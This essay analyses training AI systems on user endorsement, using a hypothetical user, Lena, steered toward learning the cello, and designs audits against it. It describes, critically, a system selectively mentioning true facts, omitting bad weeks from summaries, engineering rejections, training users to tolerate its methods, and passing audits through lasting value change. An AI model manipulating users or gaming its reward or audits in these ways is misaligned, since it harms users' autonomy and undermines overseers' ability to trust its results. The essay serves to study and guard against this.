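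The main practical problem is that a model has to predict what the idealized Lena would endorse, and training can exploit that model's errors. Suppose the model has picked up from books the idea that wise people love chamber music. Training would then teach the AI to steer users toward quartets, for the same reason that the highest-scoring of a thousand proposals tends to be one that the scorer overrates.

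With a survey in year five, developers can compare the predicted answers with real ones. They can't do this for the idealized Lena, who will never give an answer. Developers could give real people more facts and more time, and check whether those people's opinions move toward the model's predictions. That would be useful evidence about the effects of a few weeks of reflection, but much weaker evidence about a judge who differs from everyone the developers can interview.

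### Letting an AI guide the reflection

A more modest plan is to help the actual Lena think. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built an AI guide to help people reflect and used the resulting conversation as a reward function. In their first experiment, 21 people watched simple characters gather apples on a grid divided into orchards and judged whether one character was behaving respectfully.

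The guide, which ran on GPT-3.5, showed the person a varied set of examples and asked for comments. It then guessed which features the person was relying on, suggested others they might consider, and asked whether each one mattered. People who changed their minds could revise their comments. Next, the guide asked about the example whose answer it was least sure of. Finally, a language model read the whole conversation and predicted how the person would judge new examples.

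These predictions were correct 68% of the time on a measure where guessing gets 50%, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective conversation. In a second experiment, in which nine people judged moral dilemmas for a self-driving car, the system with reflection scored 65% and the one without it scored 53%. Reflection helped, but the predictions were still wrong about a third of the time. Ordinary models that learned from 30 of each person's own judgments did worse than the reflective system in the first experiment (59%) and better in the second (79%), although they needed several times as many examples.

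Blair and colleagues also report that the guide's guesses and suggestions "actively shaped" how participants defined respect. They see this as a benefit because several participants ended up with more nuanced definitions, and they may be right. But participants judged the test examples after talking with the guide. If it had given someone a new definition, that person's judgments would have reflected it, and the guide's predictions would have looked more accurate. The experiment therefore can't show whether the guide drew out definitions participants already had or gave them new ones.

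Blair and colleagues' guide had no incentive to influence whether people approved of anything. Suppose a company instead trains Lena's guide on the same endorsement score as the system that proposed the cello. Before they talk, she would rate the five years at 4.5 out of 7. The guide could mention four true, relevant things, with these invented effects on her rating: how much her playing has improved (+1), her friends in the quartet (+0.8), the lost evenings with her sister (−1.2), and the boatbuilding course she never took (−0.6). If it mentions all four, her rating stays at 4.5. If it mentions only her playing and her friends, her rating rises to 6.3. She has thought harder than before and been told nothing false, but the company has in effect let the system that proposed the cello evaluate its own proposal.

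A guide from another company, with a different objective, would remove that particular incentive, but rewarding it for predictive accuracy could create another. In the first experiment, one participant judged respect solely by whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features. The single-feature rule is easier to predict, so the guide could gain by talking people into simpler standards than they would otherwise have had.

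### What each judge can catch

The judges differ most in how they handle particular kinds of engineered endorsement. The table covers only the case where the guide is independent of the system that made the proposal.

| What the system does | Lena after five years | Lena on the first day | A model of an idealized Lena | Lena with an independent guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversells the cello at the start | Catches it if events contradict the pitch | Misses it | Catches it if the model has the facts | Catches it if the guide has the facts |
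| Leaves the bad weeks out of her summaries | Misses it | Is unaffected | Is unaffected if the model uses the full record | Catches it if the guide has the full record |
| Chooses flattering questions for the interview | Misses it | Misses it | Is unaffected | Catches it if the guide asks its own questions |
| Persuades her to value different things | Misses it | Is unaffected, but ignores good changes too | Depends on whose standards the model starts from | May notice, but judges by her new standards |

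Developers can deal with much of this by combining judges. They could record each week in a log that the system can't edit, show the log to Lena before an outsider interviews her, and compare her answers with what she said on the first day. This would expose overselling, edited summaries and leading questions.

It would help much less with a change in her values. Only the first-day Lena is completely safe from the system's persuasion, and she can't recognize an improvement that she would need her new standards to appreciate. Developers who want the cello to be able to change Lena for the better therefore have to give some weight to the judgment of a later Lena whom the system has helped to shape.

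## What an endorsement proves after it has been optimized

By the time Lena can best appreciate what the cello has done for her, the system has also had the most time to influence her. Suppose the developers accept this, train the system on endorsement for several years, and then hear her say that she stands by the project. Her answer may have become poor evidence that the cello suited her. Even if her endorsement is part of what makes the cello good for her, an endorsement produced this way may lack whatever makes endorsement valuable.

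### How much an endorsement still shows

In this example, which uses invented rates, a project is good if it fits the person who takes it up. Suppose for now that half of the system's proposals are good, both before and after it is trained on endorsement. Before training, people endorse 80% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones. Training makes the system much better at persuading people, and they then endorse 95% of the good projects and 90% of the bad ones.

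By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an endorsed project was good before the training is

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.80.

After the training it is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of projects that people endorse | 50% | 92.5% |
| Chance that an endorsed project is good | 80% | 51% |
| Share of projects that people reject | 50% | 7.5% |
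| Chance that a rejected project is good | 20% | 33% |

Lena's endorsement used to raise the chance that her project was good from 50% to 80%. Now it raises that chance by about one percentage point, although she may be just as sincere and have thought just as long.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, state the law in its original form, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The pattern here is that people endorse good projects more often than bad ones. After the training they still do, endorsing 95% of good projects and 90% of bad ones, but the difference is too small for an endorsement to be much evidence about a single project. According to Neth, such correlations weaken because optimization takes resources away from whatever the measure leaves out.

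The overall endorsement rate also becomes less informative. Before the training, a system that proposed only good projects would have scored 80%, and one that proposed only bad projects would have scored 20%. Afterwards those figures are 95% and 90%, so only five points separate the best possible system from the worst. A developer who sees the rate rise from 92% to 94% can't tell whether the projects have become much better or the system has become slightly more persuasive.

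The training may well improve the projects too. If it raises the share of good ones from 50% to 70%, people endorse 93.5% of all projects, and an endorsed project has a 71% chance of being good. Lena is then better off with this system than with the old one. But knowing that she endorsed a project raises the estimated chance that it is good by only one percentage point, from 70% to 71%. The developers would have to find out in some other way that 70% of the proposals are good.

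### Why a rejection keeps more force

After the training, a rejection still lowers the chance that a project is good from 50% to 33%. One measure of an answer's strength as evidence is the ratio between how likely it is for good projects and for bad ones. People are now only 1.06 times as likely to endorse a good project as a bad one, down from 4 times. They are twice as likely to reject a bad project as a good one, also down from 4 times. When people endorse nearly everything, both endorsement rates are close to 100%, so their ratio has to be close to 1. The rejection rates are both small, at 10% for bad projects and 5% for good ones, but their ratio can still be far from 1.

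Training on endorsement rewards the system for turning a no into a yes and never for the reverse. If Lena still says no in year five, she does so despite five years of pressure to say yes, so her answer has some of the credibility of a witness who testifies against their own interest. Her silence would not have that credibility. Sharma and colleagues similarly treat their counts of actual harm as a probable lower bound, because people can be harmed without noticing, or notice and never come back to complain.

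Developers could therefore give Lena a veto, so that the system must drop any project she rejects, even if it predicts that she would later be grateful for it. Out of 1,000 projects, a veto would have stopped 400 of the 500 bad ones before the training, along with 100 good ones. After the training, it stops 50 bad ones and 25 good ones. The veto is still worth having if letting a bad project continue does more than half as much harm as stopping a good one. But 450 bad projects now go ahead alongside 475 good ones, so the absence of a veto is little evidence that a project is good, and a company's low veto rate is little evidence that its system proposes good projects.

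On this reasoning, Lena's rejection can be enough to stop a project, but her approval is not enough to justify one. The limit on regret that Kanwal and Tran propose works similarly, since it rules out policies that exceed it but doesn't show that the remaining policies are good. A veto also has to allow for the chance that Lena will mistakenly want to quit in her second winter. It could pause the project for a month and have someone other than the system discuss it with her.

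A rejection stops being evidence that a project is bad if training makes the system better at winning people over to bad projects than to good ones. That could happen, because a user who is unhappy with a project leaves more room for persuasion. If there were equal numbers of good and bad projects, and people endorsed 95% of the good ones and 97% of the bad ones, 62.5% of the projects they vetoed would be good.

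The system can also engineer a rejection when it has something else to offer. Suppose the company earns more from cello lessons than from boatbuilding courses. The system could describe the boatyard as cold and dusty, let Lena turn it down, and then propose the cello. It would have engineered both her rejection of boatbuilding and her acceptance of the cello. Only a rejection of the project the system is promoting goes against its incentives, and even that stops being reliable if the developers train the system to avoid vetoes, because that amounts to training it on endorsement.

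### What an engineered endorsement lacks

The argument so far treats endorsement as a proxy for something else, and Goodhart's worry depends on the two being different. On the evidential view they clearly are, because Lena could say the cello is good for her when it isn't. On the constitutive view, her endorsement is part of the good itself, so a system that raises it seems to do her some good directly, whatever method it uses.

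However, if endorsement is only part of what makes a goal good, a person can endorse a goal that lacks the other parts. Neth distinguishes a subset proxy, which counts only some of the things that matter, from a correlated proxy, which counts something else that tends to accompany them. Endorsement is a correlated proxy on the evidential view and a subset proxy on the constitutive view. In Neth's model, maximizing either kind of proxy leaves little or nothing for whatever it omits.

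A crude formula shows what this means for Dworkin, who thought that music, skill and friendship improve a life only if the person endorses them. Suppose the system puts a share *s* of its effort into winning Lena's endorsement and the rest into the project, and that the good it does her is

*s* × (1 − *s*).

The best split is half and half, which gives 0.25. A system that maximizes endorsement alone sets *s* to 1, which gives 0, and Lena wholeheartedly endorses five years with nothing worthwhile in them. The formula underrates good projects, which get some endorsement without any separate effort, but it shows that something necessary can still be the wrong thing to maximize.

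Someone could avoid this by holding that endorsement is all that matters, even if it was engineered. Everyone's standards come from somewhere, and Lena's came partly from a teacher's careless remark when she was nine. On this view, if she now loves the cello, it doesn't matter that software caused this.

This is consistent, but it gives up the best argument for using endorsement, which was that it leaves the judgment to Lena and not to a product team. If any endorsement will do, the team can choose whichever project it finds easiest to make her love, and so decide what she will think before asking her. The easiest option might be no project at all, along with a weekly conversation that teaches her to be content with television.

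Most people drawn to the constitutive view will prefer to say that an endorsement has to come about in the right way. Dworkin's proviso, which discounts endorsements won by weakening a person's ability to reflect, is one version. Landes, Francis and Everett suggest another in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Someone who changes their mind because an AI's reasons convince them may grow in understanding, while someone who simply defers to it may stop growing or even go backwards. Their participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, yet AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas persuaded them just as much. They did pay attention to the reasons, though, and few adopted advice that came with bad justifications, according to a summary in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026).

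That would help Lena more against a system that gave her bad reasons than against one that had learned which true reasons to mention. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which discusses robots that adapt to their users, argues that evaluators can't identify manipulation by detecting influence alone, and have to judge the influence against the user's own goals. This approach makes sense for someone who arrives with goals, but Lena came to the system because she had none for the next five years, so an evaluator would have little to compare the influence with.

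It is also unclear how long a bad start should count against an endorsement. Suppose the system proposed the cello in a week when it knew Lena was lonely, then coached her with complete honesty for five years. Sharma and colleagues warn that such effects compound, because a person who acts on a distorted judgment ends up in circumstances that reflect it. Lena's friends in the quartet and her pleasure in playing are real reasons to endorse the project, but she has them only because of that first week. It would be strange to call her endorsement worthless for that reason, or to let the system excuse any beginning by behaving well afterwards, and there is no obvious rule for how much honest coaching is enough.

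Any rule that counts an endorsement only if it came about properly reopens the gap between the score and what matters, because the year-five score records the endorsement but not its history. A developer who holds the constitutive view then has the same problem as one who holds the evidential view, since both are training on a number that is easier to raise than the thing it is supposed to represent.

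### Telling Lena how it was done

Another answer lets Lena judge the history herself. Her endorsement counts if she still gives it after learning how the system won her over. For example, an interviewer might explain that the system left the bad weeks out of her monthly summaries because people who are reminded of them give lower ratings, then hand her the full record and ask again. If she says she remembers the bad weeks and would do it all again, the omissions don't seem to have mattered much. If she is no longer sure what she thinks of the five years, her earlier answer depended on something she didn't know.

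This disclosure test needs no baseline and leaves the final judgment to Lena. It can also distinguish cases that would get the same score on a one-to-seven scale. For example, a good teacher can usually explain how they changed a pupil's taste without the pupil turning against the music.

But the test can fail a good project. Lena might be so angry about the summaries that she can't think fairly about the cello for a month. Her anger would be good evidence about the system's conduct but not about whether the project suited her, so the interviewer would have to ask about the two separately and perhaps ask again later.

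A more serious weakness is that the system can also train Lena to tolerate its methods. Over five years of weekly conversations, it could tell her that memory is always selective, that a good coach dwells on progress, and that people who go over their bad weeks make themselves miserable. These claims are plausible, and some may be good advice. When the interviewer reveals what happened to the summaries, she shrugs and says that this is what coaches are for. Her endorsement survives, but almost any endorsement would survive if the person had learned to find such methods reasonable.

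The interviewer could then tell her that the system had taught her tolerance. But if the system has also persuaded her that something shapes everyone's attitudes, she may tolerate that too, and further disclosure would have the same problem. If developers rewarded endorsements that people maintained after disclosure, training would favor conversations that made people more forgiving.

A partial remedy is to ask people the system has not yet influenced to judge its methods. Before she used the system, Lena could have said which ways of influencing her she would accept, such as encouragement, reminders or leaving things out. The developers could also describe the methods to new applicants. If 80% of long-term users accept the edited summaries and only 30% of applicants do, the system may have taught its users to accept them, or the users may have learned from experience that the summaries did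 no harm. The gap would not show which explanation is right, but it would show the developers which method to investigate. As with ordinary endorsement, failing this test is more informative than passing it.

### An audit from outside

An outside auditor can combine disclosure with other checks, each of which removes a different reason to doubt the answers. How much the auditor checks should depend on what the system does. Kanwal and Tran argue that alignment requirements should scale with a system's influence. A system that talks to Lena every week about how to live probably needs a five-year trial, but an app that suggests a weekly step count hardly does.

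The auditor first needs a group of users whose judgments never enter training. The developers then can't fit the system to those users' answers, and the auditor can detect a reward model that predicts more satisfaction than people report. But if training on other users has taught the system to write rosy summaries, the audited users receive them too, and their answers are inflated in the same way.

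Someone with no stake in the results should conduct the interviews, which removes flattering questions and some of the politeness people feel toward a coach. The interviewer also needs the weekly log that the system can't edit, to correct what Lena misremembers.

Lena would spend perhaps two months without the system before the interview. Any lift in mood from its weekly encouragement would have time to fade, and she would have to form her view without its help. But if her practice falls apart because nobody is planning it, she may think less of the cello for reasons that have little to do with whether the five years were good. After the break, she would also still own an expensive cello and still have given up her evenings with her sister. *Responsible Personalisation* notes that brief interactions rarely change behavior for long, but that the decisions they shape can be hard to reverse.

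The next step is disclosure, which researchers routinely do on a small scale. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind told all their participants at the end which version of a chatbot they had used and why, and let them ask for their data to be permanently removed. An auditor could do something similar for Lena and other users and count how many request deletion, since asking the company to delete five years of records takes more effort than saying they are annoyed. But the auditor can disclose only the methods that somebody has found.

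Finally, the auditor needs a comparison group. At the start, a lottery would assign some applicants to the system and others to an alternative, such as a printed catalogue of projects and two sessions with a human counselor. Without such a group, the figures are easy to misread. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, for example, most people who had only chatted with the chatbot about hobbies also said they had followed its suggestions. Without that comparison, the chatbot's personal advice would have looked far more influential. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of possible disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the conversations that users rated. Without random assignment, they couldn't tell whether new models, a different mix of users or growing trust explained the rise.

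The choice of comparison matters as much as having one, because an audit that compared two versions of Lena's system would miss any influence that both versions had. A study by Akbulut and colleagues had a similar limitation. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Some talked to a model that had their answers to a long survey, some to one that had their earlier conversations, and some to one that had neither. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed to people depended more on repeated exposure than on personalization. Since every group talked to an AI, the study couldn't isolate the effect of that exposure.

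Even with the right comparison group, an auditor can tell only that the system changed people's answers, not whether it did so through better projects or better persuasion. To help separate the two, the auditor could give people the same project with different coaching. If beginners endorse learning the cello much more often with the system's coaching than with an ordinary teacher's, but play no better, the difference probably comes from how the system talks to them.

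### How many people the audit needs

Suppose 80% of users endorse their projects in the company's own survey. The auditor randomly picks another group of users and interviews them after a break and full disclosure. If only 70% of that group endorse their projects, ten points of endorsement depended on the usual conditions. With the standard settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall), the number of people needed in each group is about

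(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

Smaller effects take many more people.

| What the auditor wants to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| A fall from 80% to 70% | 290 |
| A fall from 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| A fall from 80% to 78.4% | 10,100 |

The last row shows what happens if every endorsement disappears among 2% of users and nobody else changes their mind. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could learn to target a minority of that size, so an audit of 290 people per group could easily miss a system's worst behavior. Interviewing more of the people at risk would cost less than enlarging the whole sample. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of disempowerment were more common among users who were more vulnerable, more attached to the AI, more reliant on it or more inclined to treat it as an authority. A few dozen interviews with such users might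 reveal a problem that would be too diluted to notice in the average of thousands of random ones.

These numbers include only the people who finish, so an auditor who expects to lose half over five years would need to start with 580 in each group. That is still a modest number for a company with millions of users. The UK AI Security Institute ran three experiments on political persuasion by AI with more than 76,000 people, enough for about 130 comparisons of two groups of 290. The five-year wait, which those experiments didn't have, is probably a larger obstacle than finding enough people.

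### Changes that last

All these checks can miss a lasting change in what Lena values. Suppose the system has permanently persuaded her that a life without music is shallow. She says so in private, to an interviewer with no stake in the answer, after two months without the system. She has read the full record and heard how the system works, and she is more satisfied than the people who got the catalogue. She would give the same answers if she had learned to love music from an excellent teacher, so her answers can't show which of the two happened.

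The auditor can still read the transcripts to find out how the change happened. They might show that the system never mentioned anyone who lived well without music, or that Lena raised the question herself and argued about it for a year. But someone then has to judge whether the change was an improvement, and the measurements don't provide a basis for that judgment. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that once people's preferences can change, alignment is underdetermined until somebody commits to a view about which changes count as improvements.

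### Using the audit twice

Reusing the audit creates a further problem, even if none of its answers ever reach the reward model. Suppose a company builds 20 equally good versions of its system, and 70% of each version's users would endorse their projects under audit conditions. With 290 people per audit, chance typically shifts each result by about 2.7 points. The best of the 20 will score around 75%, and the company can release that version and honestly report its score. If the pass mark is 75%, each version has only about a 3% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is almost even.

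Testing the winner again on new people removes this kind of luck, but not real differences between the versions. If some versions change users' values more permanently than others, their users' endorsements will more often survive the break and the disclosure, so those versions will tend to win. The company repeats this with the next 20 versions, and after a few rounds it has selected for influence that the audit can't detect, even though no one intended this and the company never trained on an audited answer.

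An auditor can slow this down by reporting only whether a version passed, limiting the number of attempts, keeping the questions secret, and changing them. Neth discusses a proof that optimization can avoid going wrong if the measure keeps changing to track the things that currently matter most and least. But that requires measuring everything that matters, and people use proxies because they can't. Neth still thinks it is often reasonable to change a measure that turns out to be a poor one, so a company would have a weak case for objecting to new questions. New questions do little about lasting changes in values, though, because Lena would answer them by her new standards too.
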